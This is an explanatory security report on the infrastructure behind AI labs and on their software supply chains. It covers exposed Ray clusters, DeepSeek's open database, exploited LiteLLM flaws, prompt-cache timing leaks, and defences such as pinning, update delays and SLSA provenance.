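Ray, the software that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, was designed to run on a trusted network and did not require a login. Anyone who could connect to a cluster could run jobs on it. This flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in a vulnerability record, but according to BeyondMachines there was no patch, because open access was part of Ray's original design.

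Many operators connected Ray to the internet anyway. A few thousand servers were exposed during ShadowRay, the first attack campaign, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024. By November 2025, researchers had counted more than 230,000 exposed servers.

That month, Oligo Security reported a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to spread from one cluster to the next and mine cryptocurrency. Oligo believed the attackers had used AI to help write their malware. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account they were using to distribute it, but by 10 November they had moved to GitHub and were continuing the campaign.

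A job that an attacker runs on an open cluster can usually read whatever the owner's jobs can read, which may include models, training data and cloud keys. BeyondMachines reported that the attackers stole data and credentials as well as computing power. The 230,000 figure counts servers that anyone could contact, not servers that attackers had taken over, and one cluster can contain many servers. No frontier lab appears to have reported that its clusters were among them.

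Ray's design is reasonable on a well-isolated network, but it relies entirely on the network's outer boundary for security. The malware that ran on two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026 was already inside the company. If similar malware can connect to a Ray cluster where the operator has not added a login, it can start a job without a stolen password.

### DeepSeek's open database

A configuration error caused the clearest exposure that a scan has found at a developer of leading models. In January 2025, Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a newly famous Chinese lab, and "within minutes" found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Fortune (2025) reported that it contained a significant volume of chat history as well as internal data. A visitor could also have taken full control of the database's operations.

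The database software was ClickHouse, which OpenAI also uses for its logs. The exposure came from DeepSeek's configuration rather than a flaw in the software, so a newer or better-tested version would have been just as open. A list of dependencies would not reveal this kind of problem, because two labs can use the same version of the same product while only one has left it open to strangers.

It is not publicly known whether anyone found the database before Wiz did. The chats were at risk because DeepSeek had stored them in a logging system, outside any protections its main service had.

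### Vulnerabilities in LiteLLM that attackers used

LiteLLM, the gateway that attackers compromised twice in 2026, also had ordinary vulnerabilities that year. In May, CISA added a flaw in how LiteLLM checked users' keys to its catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of real attacks. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) explains that it gave attackers access to the gateway's database and might have let them change it. Attackers began using the flaw at the end of April, within days of its becoming public.

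That database holds the AI providers' keys, so an attacker could get much of what the malicious releases were designed to steal, without publishing anything on PyPI.

In June, CISA added another flaw, scored at 8.7. According to The Hacker News (2026), it let any logged-in user run commands on the gateway's machine. The login requirement did little to protect the gateways in Shriki's survey that accepted a default master key or let users in without logging in. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* also reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

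The vulnerability affected versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. The malicious releases in March were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, so a company that rolled back to the release just before them and stayed there would have avoided the malware but remained vulnerable.

CISA listed LiteLLM again on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The same update included Starlette, a Python web framework. Developers often install Starlette indirectly, as a dependency of FastAPI, a popular tool for building a model server's web interface, so an operator may be running it without knowing it.

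These entries are stronger evidence of danger than a researcher's demonstration, because attackers have used the flaws against real systems. But the entries don't show how many organisations were attacked or what they lost, and no frontier lab appears as a victim in the accounts above.

### Response times and other people's prompts

A service can also leak information when all of its software is working correctly. Before a language model starts to answer, it processes the whole prompt and produces intermediate results for each token. Many prompts begin with the same long text, such as an application's standard instructions. With prompt caching, a provider can save the results for that text and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so that the answer starts sooner.

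If all customers share one prompt cache, a quick response can reveal that somebody else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. This leak comes only from the response time, unlike the redis-py bug, which gave ChatGPT users other people's records.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They controlled both the "victim" and the "attacker" accounts, so they did not try to discover any real customer's prompt. Their test had two parts:

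1. To measure a response without help from the cache, they sent a random prompt of 5,000 letters and timed how long the first token of the answer took to arrive.
2. To measure a response that might use the cache, the victim account sent a random prompt, once or several times. The attacker account then sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of it, and they timed the response.

If the two accounts do not share a cache, both sets of timings should follow the same distribution. Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings for each set and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. They counted a result as a detection only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

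The researchers tested for caching first with a single account, then with two accounts in the same organisation, and finally with accounts in separate organisations. They ran each wider test only if the narrower one had detected caching.

| Widest sharing detected | Services |
|---|---|
| Across all customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate; embedding models from OpenAI and Azure |
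| Within one organisation | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku; OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together; Azure's GPT-4o mini |

OpenAI's cache shared across customers was for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. Its chat model's cache was not shared between organisations. Failing to detect caching is weaker evidence than detecting it, because the test did not pick up DeepSeek's prompt caching, which the company had announced.

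Timings measured from the customer's side were an imperfect guide to whether a prompt was in a shared cache. They scored between 0.71 and 0.90 on a scale where random guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Replicate's server also reported its own processing time, which separated cached from uncached prompts perfectly.

The practical risk to a typical user was probably small. An attacker would have had to guess how the prompt began while the results were still in the provider's cache. Guessing a long personal message is hopeless, but a prompt that follows a known template and differs only in a few words would be easier to guess. Gu and colleagues described the leak as possible "in principle" and reported no attacks. A provider might not notice an attack, though, because the attacker's requests would look much like anyone else's.

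Caching put details of the model at risk as well as users' prompts. Only certain model designs allow a cache to reuse the beginning of a prompt when the end is different. By detecting such reuse, Gu and colleagues found evidence that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not made public. This leaked a small piece of intellectual property, far less than the weights themselves.

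The researchers told the affected providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation. Separate caches slow a provider's service somewhat, because customers can no longer benefit from each other's prompts, but they prevent this kind of leak between customers.

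### Separation between customers on hosting platforms

Hugging Face and Replicate run models that their customers upload. Because these models can include code, both companies have to run untrusted code on shared infrastructure and isolate customers from one another.

In research published in 2024, Wiz tested the separation between customers at Hugging Face and Replicate. It uploaded models containing its own code, as any customer could have done, and at both companies the code got outside the space meant for the model. An attacker might have gained access to other customers' private models at Hugging Face, while at Replicate other customers' prompts and the models' answers were at risk. The research did not uncover a theft, and both companies worked with Wiz to fix the problems.

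Hosting companies often separate customers by running each one's work in a container. Containers on one machine share an operating system, so a flaw in the software that manages them can undermine that separation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* mentions that a vulnerability in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to its processors, became public two weeks before the Triton flaws did. Even a platform with good application code could depend on a component like this to keep its customers apart.

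A lab that serves only its own models does not need to accept model files from strangers, which removes one large danger. But chatbots that can run code for users create a similar problem, as does fine-tuning a model for a customer on data the customer supplies.

### What applies to frontier labs

The prompt-cache audit and the discovery of DeepSeek's database are the most informative about the labs, because the researchers examined the labs' own services. Both findings are quite old, though. Providers changed their caches after the audit, and DeepSeek may have reorganised its logging since January 2025.

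The code audits are harder to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic because neither has said which inference servers it uses. If they wrote their own, a flaw in vLLM may not affect them. Private software isn't necessarily safer, though, since outsiders can't audit it. Oligo found ShadowMQ in products from Meta and NVIDIA, which have plenty of skilled engineers, so at least one private inference server has probably contained a similar flaw.

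An internal network helps much more against ShadowMQ and ShadowRay than against flaws in the code that handles user inputs. Exploiting ShadowMQ or ShadowRay required connecting to a port that chatbot users have no reason to reach, and a lab can block such connections. But it has to accept users' prompts, images and files, so flaws in the code that handles them, such as the ones involving images and videos in vLLM, are more likely to matter at a lab. A gateway in front of the inference server can reject some malformed requests, but it has to let through those that look normal.

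Labs should fix flaws in internal systems even when outsiders cannot reach them directly, because an attacker may get into the network another way. A malicious package release installed on an employee's laptop or a build machine might at first expose only a few credentials. But if an inference server or training cluster on the same network accepts every connection without authentication, the attacker can gain much more access.

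### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

AI has sped up the search for vulnerabilities, and one Anthropic model has flagged an estimated 23,019 in open-source projects. But finding flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proving security properties of software instead. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had done this for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

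They started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses fuzzing, which means feeding libraries huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since there are more possible 40-byte inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

Anthropic expressed the expected result of each test as a mathematical statement about a small compiled program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that the program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude proved these statements for 239 test programs, and the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

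OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) estimates a billion. The checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so people don't have to read the proofs themselves. They do have to read the statements being proved and the description of the computer the program is supposed to run on, because an error there could make a valid proof irrelevant.

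While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that could make the library write past the end of its allocated memory. Libraries that read untrusted files often have memory errors, so ruling these out for every input up to the limit improves security.

The guarantee applies to programs as Anthropic modelled them, running on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. Each program ran a single thread and included all its libraries in one file. OpenNET points out that multiple threads, libraries loaded at run time or faulty hardware could still cause problems. The proofs also cover only the parts of a library that the test programs use.

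AI servers normally use other kinds of processor and run many threads. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces a different program, to which the proof does not automatically apply. The compiler can also introduce bugs, as it did with Claude Haiku 3.5. Claude had to fix some libraries before it could prove anything about them, so those proofs do not cover companies still running the unfixed versions.

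Even a perfect proof that a program never crashes would not rule out most of the flaws in this section. Triton's comes closest to being an exception, because the main flaw in its chain was a memory error. Without crashing, a server can run code from a stranger's pickled message and a Ray cluster can accept a stranger's job. DeepSeek's database was working normally, the prompt caches returned correct answers, and redis-py could send one user a well-formed copy of another user's details.

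Proofs can cover such problems if someone first states precisely what the software should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs cheaper, writing these specifications becomes the main difficulty. In an Anthropic experiment that illustrates this, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. Anthropic then compared it with the standard interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. The differences were known edge cases, but they affected several hundred programs.

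*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved that the unmodified machine code of Signal's messaging library provides properties such as authentication and the continued secrecy of old messages after a key is stolen. To rely on the proofs, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. A lab could in principle try to prove that its cache returns a record only to that record's owner. A similar proof for a whole inference server would be considerably harder, because the server combines Python code, GPU programs and many machines working at once.

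A proof also applies only to one exact version of a program. If an attacker publishes a malicious release of a proved library under the same name, pip and npm will install it without checking for a proof. To benefit from the guarantee, a company would have to confirm that the file it installed was the one Claude had proved safe, or build the library itself and run the checker on the result.

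## Pinning, delayed updates and the cost of late patches

Pinning fixes a dependency to one version or, more strictly, to the hash of its contents, so a company installs only the file it has checked. A new version can't arrive until somebody asks for it, which keeps out both malicious releases and security fixes.

### From version ranges to lockfiles

A developer who adds a package to a program also records which versions the program will accept. The loosest common choice is a version range. In npm, the range "^1.2.0" accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, and npm installs the newest version that fits. A range brings in compatible bug fixes automatically, but it would also bring in a malicious version 1.2.1.

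Pinning an exact version stops that. A program that asks for 1.2.0 will not receive 1.2.1, whether 1.2.1 is a fix or malware. But somebody who controls a project may be able to attach an existing version number to different code, as TeamPCP did with the version tags of Trivy's GitHub action. PyPI had a smaller gap of the same kind. A release can consist of several files, and until July 2026 a project could add files to a release that was years old, so an attacker who had stolen the project's credentials might have reached people who had pinned that version. PyPI now rejects new files once a release is more than 14 days old. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, whom Willison quotes, knew of no case where anyone had abused the gap.

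A content hash protects against replaced and added files as well as new versions. The installer computes the hash of the downloaded file and stops if it differs from the recorded one. This check doesn't establish whether the original file was safe, so a developer who recorded the hash of LiteLLM 1.82.8 during the March attack would have pinned the malware.

These choices usually cover only the packages that a developer has named. A lockfile extends them to transitive dependencies. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025), which compares seven package managers, describes a lockfile as a file where the package manager saves the exact list of what it has decided to install. Willison's lockfile for just two Python tools and their dependencies had 519 lines. A lockfile without hashes still relies on version labels, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that pip freeze,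 a popular pip command, records only names and versions.

### Pinning only direct dependencies

Many developers pin the packages they chose themselves and leave the transitive dependencies to the package manager. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated the effects of this practice on npm. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects that use npm, and made a second dependency list for each, replacing version ranges with exact versions. They then used an undocumented npm option to work out what npm would have installed from both lists on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023.

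To measure the risk from malicious releases, they counted floating dependencies, the links in a project's dependency graph that accept new versions automatically. Pinning reduced the average only from 432 to 428. Meanwhile, the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 to 2.7, and the number of outdated direct dependencies from 6.0 to 8.8.

The benefit was small partly because developers control so little of their dependency graph. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones. When a developer pins the direct dependencies, other maintainers still decide which versions of the transitive ones are allowed, and most of them specify version ranges.

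Pinning can also increase the risk of attack because of how npm avoids duplicates. Suppose an app uses a logging library and a web framework, and the framework needs version 1.4 or later of the same logging library. If the app accepts a range, npm can install version 1.6 once for both. If the app pins version 1.2, npm installs 1.2 for the app and 1.6 for the framework. Each copy may bring its own dependencies, with their own ranges, which gives an attacker more packages to choose from.

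He and colleagues estimated how the effect changes with the size of the graph. If a project has *n* packages in its graph, pinning changes the natural logarithm of its number of floating dependencies (plus one) by about

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*).

That means roughly 17% fewer floating dependencies for a project with 50 packages, but about 6% more for one with 1,000. The benefit disappears at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects in the sample were at least that large.

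These figures measure opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. He and colleagues assumed that every floating dependency was equally likely to receive a malicious update and that nobody updated a pinned package all year. The second assumption overstates the number of vulnerabilities for a team that updates regularly. The backfiring is specific to npm, which can install several versions of a package side by side. Most other package managers have to find a single version of each package that works for the whole program, so pinning direct dependencies there would probably help little, but it wouldn't add packages.

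*Pinning Is Futile* recommends that application developers use a lockfile for the whole dependency graph, so its title is broader than its finding. About 44% of the GitHub projects had a lockfile. A lockfile protects only the application it belongs to, because an npm library can't pass its lockfile on to the people who install it. That protection ends when a developer regenerates the lockfile, because npm again picks the newest versions that the version ranges allow.

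The March attack on LiteLLM fits these results. According to LiteLLM, its official container image was unaffected because the build installed pinned dependencies. A developer who built their own image that day without pinning LiteLLM, the package the attackers had changed, could have received the malware.

In October, the attacker controlled the pipeline that built LiteLLM's official image, so LiteLLM's own pins could not protect it. Operators who had pinned an older image were still safe, unlike those who followed a movable label such as "latest". Customers therefore still need to pin the image themselves, even when the supplier uses pinning.

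In a second simulation, He and colleagues modelled a network of about 1.6 million npm packages in which the maintainers of 100 important, well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and caught every malicious update before accepting it. This reduced the expected spread of an attack by 30%, or by 76% if those packages could also pass their lockfiles on to users, which would require a change to npm. Both estimates are optimistic because real reviewers would miss some malware, but persuading 100 projects to do this is far more realistic than persuading a million.

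### Release-age delays and private mirrors

Pinning controls when a program gets new code. It works well with a release-age delay, which refuses any version younger than a set age, because the delay still limits which versions can enter when a developer regenerates a lockfile.

Package managers added these delay settings only recently. The first were pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm's own installer, in September 2025, according to a list that Willison took from the developer Andrew Nesbitt. npm's installer followed in February 2026, less than two months before the Axios attack. pip accepted only a fixed calendar date at the time of the March attack on LiteLLM, and began accepting a number of days in April. The recency of these settings partly excuses companies that were not delaying updates that spring.

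A private mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it uses. Developers' laptops and build machines install from the mirror, and the company decides what enters it, so a delay on new releases there applies to every machine. The two employee devices that ran the TanStack malware did not yet have OpenAI's new settings, but a mirror with a delay would have protected them if they had no other route to npm. A mirror can also prevent dependency confusion, the cause of the PyTorch nightly compromise, by reserving internal package names so that an outsider's package with the same name can't be installed instead.

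A mirror that copies each new release immediately offers no protection from malicious releases, and it may keep supplying one after the public registry has removed it. If the company can't reach the registry's warnings or doesn't act on them, the mirror leaves it exposed for longer.

### What a delay would have blocked

A delay blocks a malicious release if the registry removes the release before it reaches the minimum age. The table applies this test to five attacks described earlier and to the 2024 back door in xz, a compression tool.

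| Malicious release | Time available | One-day delay | Three-day delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) or about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 hour 45 minutes on PyPI | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Lightning, April 2026 | Hours; exact time unpublished | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
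| Axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | About 5 days | Exposed for about 4 days | Exposed for about 2 days | Blocked |
| xz, 2024 | Several weeks | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |

A one-day delay would have been enough to avoid all four 2026 attacks, whichever estimate of LiteLLM's exposure window in March is correct. The PyTorch entry is less encouraging than it looks, because people install nightly builds to get yesterday's code, and many would have switched off a seven-day delay.

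The table also covers only package registries. A delay set in pip does not apply to container images, so an operator would have needed a separate rule to keep out the infected LiteLLM images in October.

A larger sample gives similar results. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed 41 malicious npm releases, which had stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The longest known exposure was 2.5 days. A seven-day delay would have blocked 40 of the 41, and on those figures a three-day delay would have blocked just as many. However, the sample can include only discovered attacks, and no delay would keep out a back door that nobody has found.

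*Pinning Is Futile* cites earlier research in which malicious packages stayed available for an average of 209 days, and notes that the debate about version ranges assumes slow detection. The short windows described above show that this assumption no longer holds for popular packages in 2026, which weakens the case for freezing software for months and strengthens the case for waiting a few days.

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, gained a delay setting in July 2025, but few projects had adopted it by the end of April 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 1,462 active repositories with a valid Dependabot configuration among the 10,000 most-starred on GitHub. Of these, 135, or about 9%, had turned on a delay, and none of the 135 had abandoned it completely.

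The most common setting was seven days, used in 64% of the cases with a general delay. When Tanaka and colleagues could identify a motive, it was nearly always security, although many projects had simply responded to a warning from an automated checker. One repository had misspelled the setting, so its delay had no effect. The study did not count delays set in package managers or examine private code at AI labs.

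### Who installs the package first

If everyone waits a week to update, a malicious release may go undetected for that week. The March attack on LiteLLM lends some support to this objection, because FutureSearch (2026) reported the malware only after it had crashed the company's system. If FutureSearch had delayed its updates, it would not have installed the release that day and would have had nothing to report.

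The usual reply is that registries and security companies can scan a package as soon as it appears, before anyone has been harmed, and a delay gives them time to do so. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that the company's automated tools detected and blocked the March releases within seconds. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is plausible because code that gathers passwords and sends them to a stranger's server is a familiar pattern.

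Detection by a private company does not immediately protect the public. PyPI took two and a half hours to quarantine LiteLLM in March. Three days later, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of the telephone package telnyx, but the malicious release had already been available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Delaying updates by one day leaves ample time for a quarantine like either of these.

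The reply is weaker for careful attacks, because scanners look for known signs of malware and a careful attacker can avoid many of them. According to Tanaka and colleagues, whoever planted the back door in xz first spent a long time gaining the maintainer's trust. Waiting a few extra days helps only if someone is likely to spot the problem in that time. Still, the objection describes a future in which nearly everyone waits. About 9% of the surveyed projects use Dependabot's delay, so a lab that waits three days can count on many others to install an update first.

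### Known flaws in old versions

Pinning dependencies or delaying updates also delays patches. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that 21.6% of about 1.08 million npm packages had at least one vulnerability in their dependency network. It also found that the median time between the release of a vulnerable version and the publication of the flaw was about 71 months.

Another week adds little to those six years, but a delay is more dangerous once a flaw is public, because attackers then know what to look for. They began exploiting the flaw in LiteLLM's key checks within days of its publication in April.

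AI has made this pressure much greater. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of the first 100,000, so most flaws don't justify an emergency update. But if the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, and engineers have to find them in a list twice as long.

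Prompt updating can't help when no fix exists. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of the AI-discovered flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, while another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers. Many of those maintainers are volunteers, and an AI model can write a report far faster than a person can check, repair and release the code.

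AI can also speed up attacks after a fix appears. Anyone can compare the old and repaired versions of open-source software to see what changed, and LiteLLM (2026) wrote in October that people could now have an AI model do this for every release. The company therefore assumes that attacks will now follow the release of a fix instead of the later security advisory describing the flaw. If that is right, a company that delays updates by seven days could spend that week exposed to attackers who already know the flaw.

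On 6 October, LiteLLM finished fixing a critical flaw that could let a stranger take over the gateways of customers with an enterprise license. To give those customers time to update before the flaw became public, it put the fixed versions in a private registry, notified them, and did not publish the fix or the advisory until 27 October. The embargo lasted a week longer than planned because LiteLLM struggled to make sure that every customer had heard about the fix and installed it. For three weeks, its engineers also had to build, test and publish each release twice, which LiteLLM called unsustainable.

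The 21 October attack happened in the middle of this period. LiteLLM had relaxed an approval rule that week to publish fixes faster. The change probably made no difference to the attack, but the same pressure to publish quickly could weaken a check that would otherwise block a malicious release.

### Hurrying security fixes without hurrying everything

A company can delay routine updates by several days and let security fixes through at once. Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, skip the delay for security updates by default, according to PyPI. Such a tool can recognise a security update by comparing a project's installed versions with a public list of vulnerabilities. If the list contains an installed version and names a fixed one, the tool proposes the fixed version immediately.

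This exception works only if someone has labelled the fix as a security fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) uses the term "silent fix" for one released without any information linking it to a vulnerability. An update tool would treat a silent fix as routine and delay it, but an attacker who compared the two versions might identify the vulnerability on the day of its release. The same problem arises whenever a maintainer releases a fix before publishing the advisory.

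A shorter delay leaves known flaws unpatched for less time. Three days would have blocked every 2026 attack in the table and all but one of the 41 npm releases, so on the present record, extending the delay to seven days adds little protection. The longer delay might still be worthwhile on a machine that signs software or trains a model, where a malicious package could do the most harm and outsiders can't easily reach a flaw. Operators of a gateway that accepts requests from the internet have more reason to install fixes quickly, because outsiders can reach its flaws more easily.

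An attacker who controls a project can also exploit the exception if a release only has to be described as an urgent security fix to skip the delay. Requiring an advisory on the project's own page isn't much safer, because the attacker may be able to publish that too. The person who took over LiteLLM's GitHub organisation in October had an owner's control of every repository. Real emergencies give attackers a similar opportunity. The second pair of malicious Ultralytics releases appeared while users were trying to get away from the first.

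A company can make the exception narrower by requiring confirmation from outside the project, such as a reviewed entry in a vulnerability database. It can then allow only the version named there, compare its code with the version already in use, and pin the approved version by hash. A small fix is quick to read, and unexpected code that opens network connections or searches for passwords would stand out. Checking a large release that mixes the fix with months of other changes is much slower, and it may be safer to switch off the vulnerable feature until the release has been public for longer.

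## Signed provenance and the SLSA levels

Pinning a package by hash makes the installer accept only the file the developer recorded, but the hash doesn't show where that file came from. Signatures and provenance attestations are meant to show this. In 2026, attackers severely tested these safeguards by publishing malicious releases through the genuine build pipelines of TanStack and LiteLLM.

### What a signature proves

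A valid package signature, much like the one on an OpenAI Mac app, shows that someone with access to the publisher's private key signed exactly this file. That person may have stolen the key, and the file may be harmful.

Thieves can copy a stored signing key, so many projects have moved to keyless signing. A build service such as GitHub's gives each run a short-lived identity token that names the run's repository and workflow. Sigstore, a free signing service, checks the token and issues a certificate that expires within minutes. The signature then ties the file to a workflow instead of a long-lived key. npm and PyPI accept the same kind of token for trusted publishing, which lets an approved workflow upload a package without a password.

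A provenance attestation is a signed record of which system built a package, from which source and how. The usual format comes from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry standard that grades how trustworthy a build and its provenance are.

### One attestation, field by field

The table goes through the main fields that SLSA defines, filled in roughly as they would be for a TanStack package built on GitHub.

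| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The name and hash of the finished file | One version of a TanStack package |
| predicateType | The kind of record this is | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| buildType | The template the build followed | A GitHub workflow |
| externalParameters | Inputs that people outside the build platform can set | The repository TanStack/router, and its release workflow on the main branch |
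| internalParameters | Settings chosen by the platform itself | GitHub's own details of the run |
| resolvedDependencies | Files the build fetched, as far as the platform knows | The exact commit of the source code |
| builder.id | The platform that ran the build and wrote the record | GitHub's hosted machines |
| metadata | The run's ID, start time and finish time | One run of the release workflow |
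| byproducts | Extra files that may help an investigation | Logs |

Anyone checking an attestation has to treat the external parameters as untrusted, because an attacker may have set them. The internal parameters need no check, because anyone who accepts the attestation already trusts the platform. The list of dependencies may be incomplete, even at SLSA's highest build level.

An attestation has no field for the SLSA level, so the person checking it looks up the builder in their own list of build platforms and the level to which they trust each one. Two companies can therefore assign different levels to the same attestation.

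### What a consumer has to check

A draft of the standard, SLSA's *Verifying artifacts*, points out that "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it." The inspection it recommends comes down to four checks:

1. The signature on the attestation is valid and comes from a signer the consumer recognises for that builder.
2. The hash in the attestation matches the file.
3. The builder is on the consumer's list, at a high enough level.
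4. The source repository, build type and external parameters are the expected ones.

The fourth check is the hardest to set up, because someone has to decide which values to expect. A package's publisher can announce them. A consumer can also accept the values in the first version and flag any later version that differs, but this works only if the first version was sound. The problem hardly arises in the Go programming language, because a package's name is the location of its source code.

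The registry can make these checks when a developer uploads a package, which protects everyone who installs from it. Consumers who repeat the checks at installation are also protected if an attacker has compromised the registry. A separate monitoring service can also make the checks, but its warnings help only if somebody acts on them.

### The build levels and the Source Track

SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero.

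| Level | Requirement | Threat addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | The build platform automatically records how it made the package | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform also keeps runs from influencing each other and hides its signing secrets from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

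A Level 1 record is trivial to forge. Level 2 would have helped users of Codecov, a tool that measures how much of a program's code is tested. An attacker with leaked credentials replaced a file that users downloaded directly, and according to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the replacement hadn't come from the expected build. Level 3 is meant to protect against attackers who can get code into a build, for example through another run on the same platform. It doesn't cover somebody who controls the platform, such as a malicious insider at the company running it.

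None of the three levels covers whether the source code itself can be trusted. Version 1.2 of the standard added a Source Track, which has four levels and covers how code gets into a repository.

| Level | Requirement | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Developers keep the code in a version control system | Everyone can refer to one exact version |
| Source 2 | The system preserves the history and records who changed what, when and under which rules | Evidence of how each version came about |
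| Source 3 | The system continuously enforces the organisation's chosen rules | Consumers can check that the rules were in force |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | One person can't slip in malicious code alone |

SLSA illustrates the case for its fourth level with an attack on SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project. A contractor with access to the project's repository added code that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. A second reviewer could have caught the change.

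A package's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. A lab could build a container image for its inference server at Build Level 3 and fill it with packages that have no provenance. The attestation would be accurate, but malware in one of those packages would still run on the server that holds the weights.

### Releases uploaded by hand

Provenance is most useful against an attacker who has stolen a publishing credential but can't get into the build pipeline. TeamPCP was in roughly this position in March, when it uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI with a stolen token. The malicious version of Mistral's Python package had no build record in the company's repository either, and the malicious Lightning releases matched nothing on that project's GitHub page.

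If each project had always published Level 2 provenance and a customer's installer had refused anything without it, the attacker could still have uploaded the package. But they would also have had to break into the build to get an attestation naming the project's repository and workflow. The same policy would have kept out the fake torchtriton package in 2022, because a stranger who registers a familiar name on PyPI can't show that the file came from PyTorch's repository.

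LiteLLM did not have SLSA provenance when it was attacked in March. It announced afterwards that it planned to add it, so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us". A missing attestation is suspicious only if earlier releases had one, and a customer who required attestations could not have installed any version of LiteLLM. By default, pip and npm also install packages that have no attestations.

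Attackers often use stolen tokens for this, but a registry that enforced a project's expected provenance would still make many of those tokens useless for publishing malware.

### How attackers used TanStack's pipeline

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, npm accepted them through TanStack's legitimate trusted-publishing arrangement, and nobody had modified the publishing workflow. The attack later reached two OpenAI employees' devices.

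The attackers had not stolen an npm password or phished a maintainer, according to the blog post *The TanStack packages were malicious. Their provenance was valid. Both are true*. Everyone on the team used two-factor authentication. The attackers took three steps, which SLSA set out in its analysis:

1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code from their own copy of the repository. An automated check ran the proposed code with the permissions of the real project.
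2. That code put tampered files into a cache that the project's release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the tampered files. They took the run's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

npm then received packages with genuine attestations, which named the right repository, the right workflow, the main branch and GitHub's own machines. A consumer who had carried out all four checks, with GitHub's machines on their list, would have accepted them.

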